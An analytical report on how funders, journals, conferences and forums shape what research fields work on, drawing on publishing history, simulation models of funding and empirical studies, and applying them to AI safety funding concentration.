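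The policy was still in force in August 2026, when the Gates Foundation's *Unlocked* (2026) suggested several ways to publish at no cost to authors. PLOS's fee income rose in the policy's first year, so one foundation's withdrawal did not end the fee model.

The foundation still pays some publishing costs in another form. It gave PLOS $3.3 million, partly so that its grantees could publish in PLOS journals and partly for a trial of posting peer reviewers' comments on preprints. The trial closely fits the foundation's preprint policy. But PLOS already wanted to move away from per-article fees, so the foundation may simply have chosen a publisher that agreed with it.

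### Machine learning's free journals

In 2001, forty editors and editorial board members resigned from the journal *Machine Learning* because its publisher, Kluwer, charged for access to papers that researchers had written and reviewed for free. They backed the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, which Leslie Kaelbling had founded the year before and which charges neither readers nor authors. Their reputations helped the new journal become one of the most respected in the field, though *Machine Learning* also survived.

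The computer scientist Stuart Shieber estimated in 2012 that the free journal had spent less than $10 per article. Its editors and reviewers were volunteers, authors formatted their own papers, and MIT provided web hosting. eLife spent about £3,800 per article on publishing in 2025. That included the cost of professional staff and of handling the papers it turned away without review, which outnumbered those it reviewed by nearly two to one.

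Volunteers' time also has a cost. If an editor and three reviewers spend a total of 20 hours on a paper, at $50 an hour, their employers contribute $1,000 worth of labour. That labour comes from many universities and companies, and none supplies enough to act as a patron. An extra paper also brings the editors more work and no income, whereas a journal that charges author fees has a financial incentive to publish more.

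*Distill*, another free machine learning journal, was much shorter-lived. Chris Olah, Shan Carter and others launched it in 2017 to publish clear explanations with interactive diagrams. It became an important venue for interpretability research, and in 2019 it published *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* by Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell.

Distill's editors announced an indefinite hiatus in July 2021, partly because they were burnt out. They had often helped authors improve the writing and design of articles, which takes much more time than choosing reviewers. They also doubted that the kind of articles Distill published still needed a journal, since authors could publish them on their own websites.

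Later that year, Anthropic, which Olah had co-founded, started a site for its interpretability research. Readers still paid nothing, and some articles included comments from outside researchers. But a company now decided what to publish about its own employees' work. Researchers without such an employer lost *Distill*'s audience and its editors' help.

### OpenReview

Most large AI conferences now manage peer review through OpenReview, a nonprofit website that collects papers, sends them to reviewers and, if the conference chooses, publishes the reviews. The project began in 2013 and is led by Andrew McCallum, one of the editors who resigned from *Machine Learning*. The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the philanthropy of Priscilla Chan and Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg, helped it grow, according to Code for Science and Society's *Welcome and Congratulations to OpenReview!*.

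OpenReview handled more than 278,000 submissions in 2025, for over 1,300 conferences and workshops. In *A letter from recent supporters*, Pineau, Precup and colleagues call it "chronically underfunded" and put its staff at less than a third of arXiv's. If its costs are also less than a third of arXiv's $6.7 million, it spends less than about $2.2 million a year, or $8 per submission. The estimate is rough because OpenReview may pay different salaries and need more computing power.

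In November 2025 a software fault exposed the names of supposedly anonymous reviewers. Several supporters announced money the next month:

| Supporter | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Seven individuals, including Joelle Pineau, Andrew Ng, Yoshua Bengio and an anonymous donor | $1 million in total |
| NeurIPS Foundation | $500,000 |
| ICLR, another large AI conference | Double its regular contribution, a commitment from earlier in 2025 |

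The $1.5 million from the individuals and NeurIPS would cover about eight months at the estimated maximum cost. Conferences are a more natural source of steady income, because they can't easily do without the service and could add a few dollars to registration fees. But NeurIPS's *Supporting Our Community's Infrastructure* (2025) describes its gift as a donation, not a charge for each paper. ICLR (2025) promises only to keep reviewing whether to give more.

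AI companies also support OpenReview, directly and through the conferences they sponsor, but each conference appoints its own reviewers. The conferences' shared dependence on OpenReview is a bigger risk than influence from these companies. If OpenReview ran out of money, nearly all the conferences would have to find new software at the same time.

### How concentrated grants to open research services are

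*The state of open infrastructure grant funding* (2025) describes how Invest in Open Infrastructure tried to measure the grants that free research services receive. The organization's researchers collected grant records from funders' websites and public databases, then searched the titles, descriptions and recipients for terms connected with the services in its catalogue. They checked the matches by hand, removed duplicates and converted the amounts to dollars.

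They also separated grants to a service from grants for research that uses it. For example, a grant to improve arXiv is "direct", while a grant for a study of arXiv's papers is "adjacent". The method leaves out membership fees and free help from host universities. When several services share a grant, it usually doesn't show how much each received.

The 2026 edition of Invest in Open Infrastructure's *Where the money goes* covers $663 million in grants from 47 funders since 2001. Of that, $192 million went directly to services and $411 million to research that depends on them. The split is approximate because an automated classifier helped sort the grants.

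*The 2026 State of Open Infrastructure report* (Invest in Open Infrastructure, 2026) found that 22 of the 34 services with more than one direct grant got them all from a single country. For instance, nine countries fund research that relies on arXiv, but only one gives grants to arXiv itself. The US National Science Foundation directly supports 13 services. Political decisions in Washington can therefore affect many services at once, and $42.1 million in active US federal grants is at risk from budget cuts and related changes.

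The 2025 edition gives enough dollar amounts to calculate the same concentration index as for AI safety:

| Money counted | Index | Equivalent number of equal funders |
|---|---|---|
| Direct grants to all the services, 2001–2024 | 0.10 | 10 |
| Open Science Framework, a site for sharing research plans and data | 0.44 | 2.3 |
| Dryad, a data archive | 0.52 | 1.9 |
| AI safety grants, 2025 | 0.54 | 1.8 |

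Open research services as a group have a much wider range of funders than AI safety does. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the 0.10 includes funders that gave in different years. But funding for an individual service can be almost as concentrated as funding for the whole AI safety field. The National Science Foundation supplied 69 percent of Dryad's direct grants, and Arnold Ventures, a private philanthropy, supplied 62 percent of the Open Science Framework's.

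Funders would also rather pay to build services than to run them. Of the $192 million in direct grants, $105 million paid for research and development and only $64 million for operations. Gibson and Thaney (2026), who run Dryad and Invest in Open Infrastructure, want research budgets to include money for operations. They clearly stand to benefit from this, but they also report that nearly 200 research data repositories have closed in the past 25 years, more than half of them since 2018.

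AI safety funders have been more flexible about paying for upkeep. Open Philanthropy's general support let Lightcone pay moderators and maintain LessWrong without having to propose a new feature for each grant. A data archive with several funders may be safer if one leaves, but it may still struggle to find anyone who will pay for routine repairs.

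## Models of how funding changes what a field works on

A funder can change what a field works on in four ways:

| Route | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | The funder backs people who already hold a view, so they can hire and publish more | A foundation expands a lab whose agenda it likes |
| Calls for topics | The funder lists subjects it will pay for, and researchers move to them | Coefficient Giving's 2025 call listed 21 research areas |
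| Guessing | Researchers guess what the funder wants and write accordingly | A writer softens a criticism before applying for a grant |
| Meetings | The funder, or an organiser it pays, decides who meets whom | A workshop doesn't invite a critic |

Of the ways funding can change a field, only guessing what funders want requires anyone to change what they say. A researcher who answers a call for interpretability proposals changes subject, but can still say honestly that interpretability will probably fail. Researchers who insist that money has never affected their opinions may be right, but funding could still have changed their field through selection, calls for topics and meetings.

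Academics also guess what funders want. Avin points out in *Centralised Funding and Epistemic Exploration* that a scientist writing a proposal has to balance what interests her against what might get funded. These guesses can be wrong. A grantee who leaves out criticism of Anthropic for fear of offending Moskovitz may push the field in a direction Moskovitz doesn't want.

The effects also fade differently when the money stops. People who were only guessing what a funder wanted to hear can immediately start saying something else. Those whom a funder selected will probably keep their views, but some will have to find other jobs.

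### Two schools that grow at different speeds

Suppose a field has two schools of thought with 50 researchers each. Funders like one of them more, so it grows by 20 percent a year while the other grows by 5 percent. After *t* years, the favoured school's share of the field is

1 / (1 + (1.05/1.20)^*t*).

| Year | Favoured school | Other school | Favoured school's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50% |
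| 5 | 124 | 64 | 66% |
| 10 | 310 | 81 | 79% |

In year five, two out of three researchers belong to the favoured school, although nobody has changed their mind and the less favoured school has grown every year. A newcomer may conclude that the favoured school has won the argument. The favoured school also has about twice as many people to vote for its posts and train students.

If funders started treating the schools equally in year five, the favoured school would keep its 66 percent share. For the schools to be the same size again by year ten, the smaller one would have to grow by 37 percent a year while the larger one kept growing at 20 percent.

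This isn't necessarily bad, since a good funder should help the favoured school grow faster if it does better work. But once money has driven the growth, the number of people who hold a view reflects the funder's judgment more than their own.

### Honest researchers in a biased field

Selection had terrible results in cardiology. Irregular heartbeats come before most heart attacks, so many doctors in the 1980s prescribed drugs to suppress them. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) describes how researchers disagreed about how to test these drugs. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard checked whether patients survived, which took years. Joel Morganroth and others checked whether the heartbeat became regular, which took days or weeks and made the drugs look good.

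Drug companies funded researchers like Morganroth. They also convened a conference on how regulators should evaluate their drugs and arranged for him to chair it. Researchers with other views attended, but none gave a talk. When one company-funded researcher found potentially deadly side effects, the companies cancelled his contracts. A large trial reported in 1989 that the drugs made patients more likely to die. By one estimate, the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people or more.

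Morganroth had favoured the same method before the companies paid him, and several company-funded researchers helped lead the trial that exposed the danger. Holman and Bruner therefore think the companies biased the field without corrupting anyone, and they built a computer model to check that this is possible.

In the model, 20 researchers choose between giving patients a drug and giving them nothing. Patients recover 45 percent of the time with the drug and 50 percent without it. In each round, every researcher runs 50 to 100 trials of whichever option they think is better, then updates their beliefs using their own results and their colleagues'. Their methods differ, so some honestly measure the drug as working better than it does. Occasionally someone leaves, and a newcomer copies the methods of one of the remaining researchers. Newcomers are more likely to copy researchers who run more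 trials.

A company then pays for extra trials by any researcher whose method makes the drug look more than 3 percentage points better than it is. Suppose each of the 20 researchers was running 75 trials, and five of them qualify. Before the company's funding, those five trained a quarter of the newcomers. If the company pays each of them for another 100 trials, they run 875 of the 2,000 trials and train 44 percent of the newcomers.

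In the simulations, even modest company funding made the researchers significantly less likely to settle on the better option, and more funding reduced their chances further. The funding had no such effect when all the researchers used the same method, because the company then had no methods to choose between.

Holman and Bruner then added an independent funder that supports anyone who runs more than 75 trials a round. This made the bias worse, because company money could push researchers over that threshold. For example, a researcher who can run 60 trials alone and 20 more with company money qualifies, while a colleague who runs 70 without help doesn't. When the independent funder ignored company-funded trials, the researchers found the better option much more often.

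Much of this fits AI safety. Researchers disagree about what counts as progress, and some methods give results faster than others. An experiment on an existing AI model may take months, while a theory of agency may take many years to produce anything an outsider can check. Established researchers also train newcomers through programmes such as MATS.

A second funder could easily repeat the independent funder's mistake by judging applicants on their papers or LessWrong karma. This would favour people who already have grants from Coefficient Giving and therefore more time to write. The new funder would lower the field's concentration index, but the favoured agendas would move further ahead. It could instead compare what applicants achieved per dollar. That would be more practical than ignoring all work funded by Coefficient Giving, which supplies most of the field's money, because little would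 be left to judge.

The model's calculation doesn't depend on the company's motives. Unlike the company, a charitable foundation presumably wants the right answer rather than a particular one, but it would cause the same bias if it sincerely preferred the misleading method. A more important difference is that the company in the model knows exactly how each method is biased, while a foundation has to guess from past work.

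The researchers in the model can also see how many patients recover, whereas nobody can count the AI catastrophes that a research agenda has prevented. With less evidence to correct them, newcomers to AI safety may rely more on what their supervisors taught them, so selection could have a larger effect there than in medicine.

The result reverses if the funder prefers the more accurate method. If the drug companies had paid only for studies of survival, cardiologists would probably have learned the truth sooner.

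### A panel or a lottery

Avin, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, modelled how a central funder should choose between familiar and unfamiliar projects. In the model, each square on a map is a possible project, neighbouring squares are similar projects, and a square's height is the project's value. A 100-by-100 map has 10,000 projects and 50 researchers.

Each grant lasts two to seven years. Researchers who finish a project propose the most valuable neighboring project and compete for money with newcomers who propose projects at random places on the map. On average, about one in five applicants gets a grant.

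The map changes as people work. A finished project loses all its value, since there is little to gain from making the same discovery twice. A major discovery also lowers the value of similar projects and creates a new hill elsewhere.

Avin compared several ways of choosing:

| Funder | How it chooses |
|---|---|
| All-knowing | Funds the most valuable proposals anywhere on the map |
| Panel | Funds the most valuable proposals within two squares of a past or present project |
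| Lottery | Picks proposals at random |
| Half and half | Gives half the grants to the panel's favourites and half by lottery to proposals the panel can't judge |
| Old boys | Keeps funding the original researchers |

The panel represents peer review, which tends to mark down very unfamiliar proposals. It can see at most 21 squares for each researcher, so at the start it can judge no more than about a tenth of the map.

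Over 50 simulated years on large maps, the lottery and the half-and-half funder produced much more value than the panel. The panel kept sending people to hills whose best discoveries others had already made, while the lottery sometimes put someone on a new hill by chance. *Centralised Funding and the Division of Cognitive Labour*, which uses a very similar model, reports that on small maps a funder that relies on past results does slightly better than a lottery.

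Better information helps the panel, but the half-and-half funder still beat it when the panel could see four or five squares ahead. At five squares, the panel could judge up to nearly half the map from the start. The all-knowing funder did best when only finished projects lost value. With all three kinds of change, it did only about as well as the lottery on large maps, probably because a project that looks valuable today may have lost its value by the time the grant ends.

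The map of possible AI safety projects is probably large. If each of Coefficient Giving's 21 research areas contains about 500 distinct projects, there are more than 10,000. The map also changes even if nobody in the field does anything, because each new generation of AI models makes some projects obsolete and others possible. Both its size and these changes favour a funder that explores.

Other features of the field favour a panel. In Avin's simulation, all researchers are equally able, so a lottery never wastes a grant on someone incompetent. None of the simulated projects does harm, whereas some AI safety projects might speed up dangerous research, and a single careless funder can be enough to start one (the "unilateralist's curse"). The simulation runs for 50 years, but someone who expects dangerous AI systems in five years has time for about one round of grants, and may prefer to use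 it to fund the best projects already known.

The panel in the model also has to wait for proposals, whereas Coefficient Giving seeks out most of its grantees and can direct people to unexplored topics. To do that, it would need to know which topics it was neglecting, information the panel in the model doesn't have.

Wu and O'Connor (2022) note in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* that most proposals for real funding lotteries would first reject clearly weak applications. In AI safety, that first check could also remove dangerous projects. Wu and O'Connor think lotteries are most useful when a field has time to explore and its members reasonably disagree about what is promising. AI safety researchers do disagree about this, but many doubt they have time to explore.

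### When everyone reads the same forum

Researchers can also abandon a good idea too early because they share their results too widely. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, Zollman gives the example of four medical researchers and a new treatment that is better than the old one. They initially put the chance that it is better at 33, 49, 51 and 66 percent. Only the two who think it is probably better test it, and both happen to get slightly discouraging results.

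After everyone hears both results, the four estimates fall to 18, 30, 32 and 46 percent. All four researchers now use the old treatment, so nobody collects the evidence that would prove them wrong. If the most optimistic researcher had known only their own result, their estimate would have been about 56 percent and they would have kept testing.

Zollman then simulated groups of up to about ten researchers. When each researcher heard from only two neighbours, the group found the better treatment more often than when everyone heard from everyone, but it took much longer. Among groups of six, those with fewer connections were generally more reliable.

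Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor found in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) that the benefit of fewer connections mostly disappears when the problem gets easier. In Zollman's simulations, the better treatment worked 50.1 percent of the time and the other 50 percent. With ten researchers, raising 50.1 to 51 percent cut the benefit to less than 2 percentage points, and at 52.5 percent it was gone. Larger groups also gain little from having fewer connections. With 100 researchers, the fully connected group was right 99.12 percent of the time and took 20 rounds on average, while the sparsely connected group was always right but took 1,977. At one round a week, that is five months compared with 38 years.

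LessWrong makes AI safety a fairly connected field because voting brings the same popular posts to most readers. A widely read post that reports a disappointing experiment could therefore persuade many people to drop an agenda at the same time. AI safety also has the features that make early agreement dangerous: few people work on each agenda, they have little data, and it is hard to tell which agenda is better.

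However, if a commenter on a forum shows that the disappointing experiment had a flaw, readers can correct their views. The researchers in Zollman's model can't do this. They also never keep working on something they think will probably fail, whereas some real researchers stick with an unpopular agenda for years. Rosenstock and colleagues also discuss earlier work by Holman and Bruner, which found that connections help when some participants are biased and only want to persuade the others. An open forum may therefore limit the harm a biased funder can do, even if it spreads honest mistakes faster.

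A funder can affect these connections by paying for one large campus or for several offices in different cities. But it can also keep people from agreeing too soon without separating them. In another set of simulations, which Rosenstock and colleagues rechecked, researchers sometimes tried the option they thought was worse. Groups with fewer connections did better when researchers did this 5 percent of the time, but fully connected groups did better when they did it 35 percent of the time. A patron worried about early agreement could therefore keep the forum as it is and pay some people to continue working on unpopular agendas.

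### When one funder does better than many

Researchers are unlikely to do enough of this work without such a patron. Someone who explores an unpromising idea will probably fail, but everyone else learns from the attempt. *Beliefs and Social Networks* (Zollman, 2025) describes exploration as a kind of public good for this reason.

Wu and O'Connor suggest that a central funder could give most of its money to the leading theories and some to the others, with long grants for labs that might otherwise lose support. This is harder to arrange with many funders who don't coordinate.

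Suppose everyone agrees that agenda X has a 60 percent chance of being the right approach and agenda Y has a 40 percent chance. The wrong approach always fails, and the right one succeeds 80 percent of the time with $5 million and 90 percent of the time with $10 million.

| Who decides | X gets | Y gets | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten funders who each give $1 million to the likelier agenda | $10 million | $0 | 0.6 × 0.9 = 54% |
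| One funder who divides $10 million | $5 million | $5 million | 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 80% |

Each of the ten funders has made a choice that is sensible on its own, but together they have wasted half their money on a small improvement to X. They could do as well as the single funder if they knew one another's plans, since some would then switch to Y. The S-process and Lightcone Commons both help with this. The single funder's advantage in this example comes from seeing all the grants together, which doesn't require one organisation to own all the money.

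If a single funder's staff wrongly thought Y had no chance, they would give everything to X, and the chance of success would fall back to 54 percent. Ten funders who made up their own minds, instead of all following the same few evaluators, might include two or three who preferred Y.

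## What studies have measured about funding, meeting places and research direction

Economists have studied how scientists respond when a funder offers them money to work on a different topic, when a meeting is suddenly cancelled, and when they gain new neighbours. Most of this evidence comes from medicine and political science, so it applies to AI safety only with some adjustment.

### What it takes to change a scientist's topic

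The US National Institutes of Health, the world's largest funder of biomedical research, lets scientists propose their own projects. It also issues calls for work on narrow topics, such as treatments for opioid abuse or brain tumours in children, and sets aside about $2 million to $3 million for each call. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) used these calls to estimate how much money it takes for a scientist to change research direction.

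Myers scored how similar each call was to each scientist's earlier papers, then looked at who applied. A topic that appears in both documents adds

*m* × *n* / *f*

to the score, where *m* and *n* measure the topic's prominence in each document and *f* is how common it is in the literature as a whole. A shared topic that is 100 times rarer than another therefore counts 100 times as much.

*Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports that similarity to past work mattered far more than the money on offer. Being in the top 1 percent for similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

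Suppose a virologist has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. Testing a dengue vaccine in the same species would be an unusually close next project. Developing a DNA vaccine against a monkey virus related to HIV would be about as big a change as scientists typically make. Myers estimates that the virologist would need about four times the expected funding to choose the DNA vaccine project over the dengue project.

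Expected funding is the size of a grant multiplied by the chance of getting it. If a funder raises an applicant's chance from 10 to 40 percent, expected funding quadruples without a larger grant. Coefficient Giving does something similar when it approaches a researcher directly instead of waiting for applications.

In *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented* (2019), Myers estimates that it costs about $4 million to change a scientist's work by 30 percent, which is more than any common NIH grant. Myers also compared scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of funding differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. Those who won funding published more, and their papers were closer to the topic of the call for proposals, but both effects faded after four to five years.

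These estimates may overstate the price for popular topics. NIH staff told Myers that they often use calls to fill gaps in their portfolio, so many calls concern subjects that scientists had been avoiding. Members of Congress also ask for research on particular diseases, which could bias the estimates in either direction. The calls may still be worth the extra cost, because they seem to attract more productive scientists.

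Changing research direction probably costs less in AI safety than in biology, where a single piece of laboratory equipment can cost more than $100,000. Many AI safety researchers need only a computer and access to a model. Newcomers have even less to give up, so Coefficient Giving's 2025 call for work in 21 research areas probably influenced their choice of topic more than that of established researchers, who could apply under the areas they already worked in.

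### Long grants and large grants

In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the NIH to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two but advised him to drop the third, an attempt to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells. Capecchi put almost all his effort into it anyway, knowing that failure would probably end his funding. Four years later the reviewers wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." In 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for the work.

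Few scientists would take that risk. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) tested whether a more patient funder encourages more of them to take it. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute typically funds people rather than projects, for five years at a time, and usually renews them at least once. Its first review is lenient, and anyone it drops gets two more years of money. A standard NIH grant lasts three to five years and pays for a specified project.

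The study followed 73 scientists whom the institute appointed between 1993 and 1995. It compared them with 393 winners of early-career prizes, most of whom would have needed NIH grants. The comparison gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled the institute's scientists. Excluding people with no good match left 69 of the institute's scientists and 348 prize winners.

| Type of paper | Effect of an appointment |
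|---|---|
| All papers | 39% more |
| Among the most-cited 5% | 55% more |
| Among the most-cited 1% | 96% more |
| Less successful than anything the scientist had published before | 35% more |

The appointed scientists also moved further from their earlier topics and used newer keywords. The increase in their failures is evidence that they were taking more risks, since picking rising stars would not by itself lead to more failures.

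However, the institute did not choose scientists at random, and its judges may have been good at spotting those who were about to try something new. It also gave the scientists it chose a lot of money, and they published no more papers per dollar than NIH-funded scientists did.

The two groups published at similar rates for about three years, and the appointed scientists pulled ahead only after four or five. Even Redwood Research's large grant from Coefficient Giving covers only two years, and many smaller AI safety organisations apply to SFF again every year. General support, like the institute's funding, lets these organisations change plans, but they may still avoid a project that won't produce results before their next application.

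Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen (2020), in *Concentration or dispersal of research funding?*, screened 3,567 articles and reviewed 92 of them to examine whether funders should give a few large grants or many small ones. Nineteen studies compared grant size with scientific performance. In 17 of these, larger grants had no effect, a negative effect or a benefit that levelled off above some amount.

The amount of funding at which returns began to diminish varied widely. At one NIH institute, laboratories gained little from funding above about $250,000 to $300,000, and those with more than $750,000 published less. At another, returns only began to diminish at about $4.5 million. In South Africa, each extra paper from holders of prestigious research chairs cost 22 times as much as one from equally good researchers without a chair.

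Almost half of the 92 articles covered medicine, and more than half concerned the United States or Canada. Most studies measured performance by counting papers or citations, which could miss the value of a large project that produces one important result. Many of the articles were opinion pieces, so the majority in favour of spreading money more widely is weaker evidence than the findings of the 17 studies.

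The review is about how many researchers share the money, while the concentration index for AI safety is about how many funders supply it. One dominant funder can make hundreds of small grants, and ten independent funders can all support the same laboratory. The results also don't carry over easily to a forum. Two researchers with $700,000 each may well discover more than one with $1.4 million, but dividing LessWrong's funding between two copies of the site would also divide its readers.

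### The dispute over the Rockefeller Foundation

The best-known case of a foundation trying to redirect a science is the Rockefeller Foundation's support for biology. Warren Weaver, a mathematician, took over its natural sciences programme in 1932 and spent much of its budget bringing the methods of physics and chemistry into biology. In 1938 he called the new field "molecular biology". The foundation paid for expensive instruments and supported many of the people who later made the field famous.

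The historian Robert Kohler portrayed Weaver as an active manager who sought out promising scientists and built up a field around them. Pnina Abir-Am challenged this view in 1982, arguing that the foundation favoured established scientists and new instruments over new ideas, and that it failed to give lasting support to a Cambridge group with an ambitious plan for theoretical biology. On her account, Weaver's programme later got credit for discoveries it had not foreseen. Lily Kay later went further than Kohler and argued that the foundation's social aims had shaped the kind of biology it funded.

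These positions are partly compatible. A foundation can speed up the use of new instruments without supplying the ideas that make them useful. It is much harder to say what biologists would have done without Weaver. Physicists and chemists were already becoming interested in living things, and the foundation backed so many good laboratories that some were likely to succeed. Future historians will have the same problem with Coefficient Giving, which supports so much of AI safety that almost any success in the field will have some connection with its money.

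### A cancelled conference and a moving campus

A comparison is easier to find for a single meeting. In August 2012 the American Political Science Association cancelled its annual meeting in New Orleans less than 48 hours before the start because Hurricane Isaac was approaching. It had already published the programme, so researchers knew who would have been there. *Lost in the Storm*, by Campos, Leon and McQuillin, compares this meeting with the association's three previous ones and with a similar annual conference in the Midwest that took place as usual. The data cover 17,467 academics.

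The cancellation made people on the programme 16 percent less likely to write a paper with another participant over the next few years. The drop was in collaborations between institutions, and the joint papers that were published appeared in journals ranked five places lower on average. In an earlier version of the study, the expected number of joint papers was 624 and the actual number was 548, according to Times Higher Education.

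The 76 missing papers may not be a loss to political science, because the researchers may have written other papers alone or with colleagues elsewhere. If each of the 4,203 people on the programme would have spent $1,000 to attend, attendance would have cost about $55,000 per missing paper. That would be expensive if joint papers were the only benefit, but people also go to conferences to get attention for work they have already done. *The Role of Conferences on the Pathway to Academic Impact* (Leite Lopez de Leon and McQuillin, 2020), a companion study of 29,142 papers, found that presenting a paper raised its chance of being cited within four years by five percentage points.

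The hurricane also cancelled the association's job market, which may explain some of the missing collaborations. But the programme listed co-authors who had never planned to travel, which would make the conference look less useful than it was.

Sharing a building has a larger effect. The Jussieu campus in Paris contained so much asbestos that from 1997 its laboratories had to move in five waves over 17 years, often at short notice and with little say over where they went. Catalini (2018), in *Microgeography and the Direction of Inventive Activity*, used the moves to study 39,527 papers. Before the moves, laboratories in the same building were 2.75 times as likely to work together as those in different buildings, but some had presumably chosen to be near their collaborators, a problem that the forced moves largely remove.

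Over the period, 383 pairs of laboratories became neighbours, which made them 3.5 times as likely to collaborate. About one pair in 250 wrote a paper together in a given year, so an average pair's chance would have risen to only about one in 70. The 248 pairs that the moves separated kept collaborating at about the same rate, probably because they already knew each other.

Neighbours also started to work on more similar topics and cite more of the same papers, even when Catalini excluded the papers they had written together. When laboratories were separated, their research became less similar. A funder that pays for one large campus may therefore make research agendas more alike without choosing any of them. Closing a shared office could cause people's research interests to diverge, even if they stay friends.

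The effect on collaboration came mostly from pairs who would otherwise have had trouble finding each other, such as those in distant subjects. Papers by these pairs were also more likely to be highly cited. In an experiment at Harvard Medical School by Boudreau and colleagues, which Catalini discusses, researchers randomly assigned to the same room for only 90 minutes became 75 percent more likely to apply for a grant together.

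These results suggest that a meeting with people from a neighbouring field would create more new collaborations than another gathering of people who already read the same forum. But an organiser might find it harder to explain to an AI safety funder why they were inviting people who don't yet belong to the community.

### Company money and two separate literatures

The nearest such field is AI ethics, which studies harms that AI systems already cause, such as discrimination. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) examined 6,442 papers from 12 large machine learning and language-processing conferences between 2020 and 2025. It found that 83 percent of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics.

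That percentage means little without the size of each group. If a fraction *p* of researchers belonged to one group and everyone chose partners at random, the share of collaborations within a group would be

*p*² + (1 − *p*)².

If co-authors were paired at random, 50 percent of collaborations would fall within a group when the two groups are equal in size, 68 percent when one has four fifths of the researchers, and 82 percent when one has nine tenths. But the study also found that safety and ethics researchers were further apart in the wider co-author network and harder to connect through it, so the separation is probably real.

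Funding may contribute to the gap, since safety researchers can get grants and meeting invitations from funders that mostly ignore ethics research. But the two groups would probably be somewhat separate anyway, because they disagree about which harms matter most. The study covers only conference papers, so it misses arguments between the two groups on forums and social media. Funders could test how much of the gap comes from a lack of contact by paying for a few mixed workshops and randomly assigning people to rooms, as the Harvard experiment did.

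Companies are a much larger source of money for AI research as a whole. Gnewuch (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, compared papers from 2018 to 2022 by their source of funding:

| Source of funding | Share of papers that were highly cited |
|---|---|
| Companies | 12% |
| Other funders | 4% |
| None | 2% |

The threshold for "highly cited" comes from the h5-index, the largest number *h* such that *h* papers from the past five years have at least *h* citations each.

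Companies may have improved the papers by providing computing power or funded researchers who were already successful. They may also prefer subjects that many people cite. If companies mainly help by providing computing power, public funders could reduce the difference by offering it too, but that would do little if companies are just better at picking popular researchers.

Gnewuch also found that company-funded papers increasingly cited one another, cited fewer unfunded papers and tended to cite recent work. Growth could explain some of this, since researchers have more company-funded papers to cite as companies fund more of them. The preference for recent work might also reflect newer topics. Still, a student who learned the field by following these citations would see less and less unfunded research. Forum essays are especially easy to miss, since researchers writing conference papers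 may not think of citing them.

None of these studies measured whether company money changed researchers' conclusions. A study could test this by comparing the conclusions of company-funded and other papers about the same AI model, ideally with the comparison made by readers who don't know who funded each paper.

### What successful people say influenced them

The most detailed study of AI safety's own venues is qualitative. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues describe a community that sustains itself through online forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. They argue that these activities reinforce one another. For example, a student might find a question on a forum, get advice on working on it, enter an essay in a prize competition and then join a research group that posts on the same forum.

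This account explains how shared assumptions could spread without any funder demanding agreement. But most sciences have similar loops of lectures, supervisors and prizes, so these loops don't show that AI safety is unusually closed. Testing that would require comparing how often critics of their field's shared assumptions win prizes or get jobs in AI safety and in other fields.

Open Philanthropy tried to measure the influence of such venues directly. It surveyed about 200 people in 2020 and about 350 in 2023, asking what had led them to work on risks to humanity's future, including AI, and what had helped them do it. It invited people who were already doing work it valued, or who seemed likely to do so. This is a reasonable way to learn which programmes successful people remember, and it can help a funder choose between them. If hardly anybody mentions an expensive fellowship, the funder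 has a reason to look at it more closely.

The surveys can't show whether a venue did more good than harm, because people it put off were unlikely to be invited to take them. Suppose 60 students who read a forum go on to successful careers in AI safety. Of those 60, 45 credit the forum, but 30 of the 45 would have entered the field anyway. Another 20 promising students would have joined if the forum hadn't struck them as hostile or strange. The forum would then have added 15 people to the field and kept out 20, but a survey of the 60 would miss the people it kept out.

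| | Number of people |
|---|---|
| Successful people with the forum | 60 |
| Would not have joined without it | −15 |
| Would have joined if the forum had not put them off | +20 |
| Successful people without the forum | 65 |

In this example, the field has five fewer people because of the forum, yet three quarters of those surveyed would credit the forum. With different numbers, the forum could have added 40 people, and the survey result might be the same.

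People also find it hard to say what they would have done otherwise. Someone who chose AI safety after reading LessWrong may not know that a friend would have mentioned the subject a month later. People who depend on the funder may unintentionally overrate the venues it supports, or the ones they use themselves.

An oversubscribed conference or training programme could better measure the effect of attendance by choosing its last 50 participants by lottery from the 100 borderline applicants, then following all 100 for several years, including any who leave the field. Organisers would lose little by using a lottery, because they would have struggled to rank those applicants anyway. This method would work less well for a forum that anyone can read.

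### Which agendas have grown, and why

Counting papers or grants by research agenda over several years would help show whether agendas change in response to funding. The existing figures are too coarse for this. *Mind the Gap!* divides papers between safety and ethics, while lists of SFF's grants can show that it has moved towards AI and away from subjects such as nuclear war. Even sorting grants by cause is difficult, since about $2.5 million of SFF's 2025 money went to organisations that work on both AI and other causes. Sorting by agenda would be harder, because a single safety laboratory may pursue four or five.

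The timing and authorship of papers would help show why a research agenda grew. If grants caused the growth, papers should increase a year or two after the money arrives, mainly among the people who received it. If a striking result caused it, researchers without grants should also take up the work. If companies were pursuing their own interests, the growth should begin among their employees and favour work that also improves their products.

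Interpretability fits the last two patterns better than the first, at least in its early years. Chris Olah and others were doing this research at AI companies before philanthropic money for AI safety became plentiful, and published some of it in *Distill*. When Open Philanthropy asked for interpretability proposals in 2021, Olah wrote the description of what it wanted. His agenda therefore influenced the funder before its money influenced other researchers.

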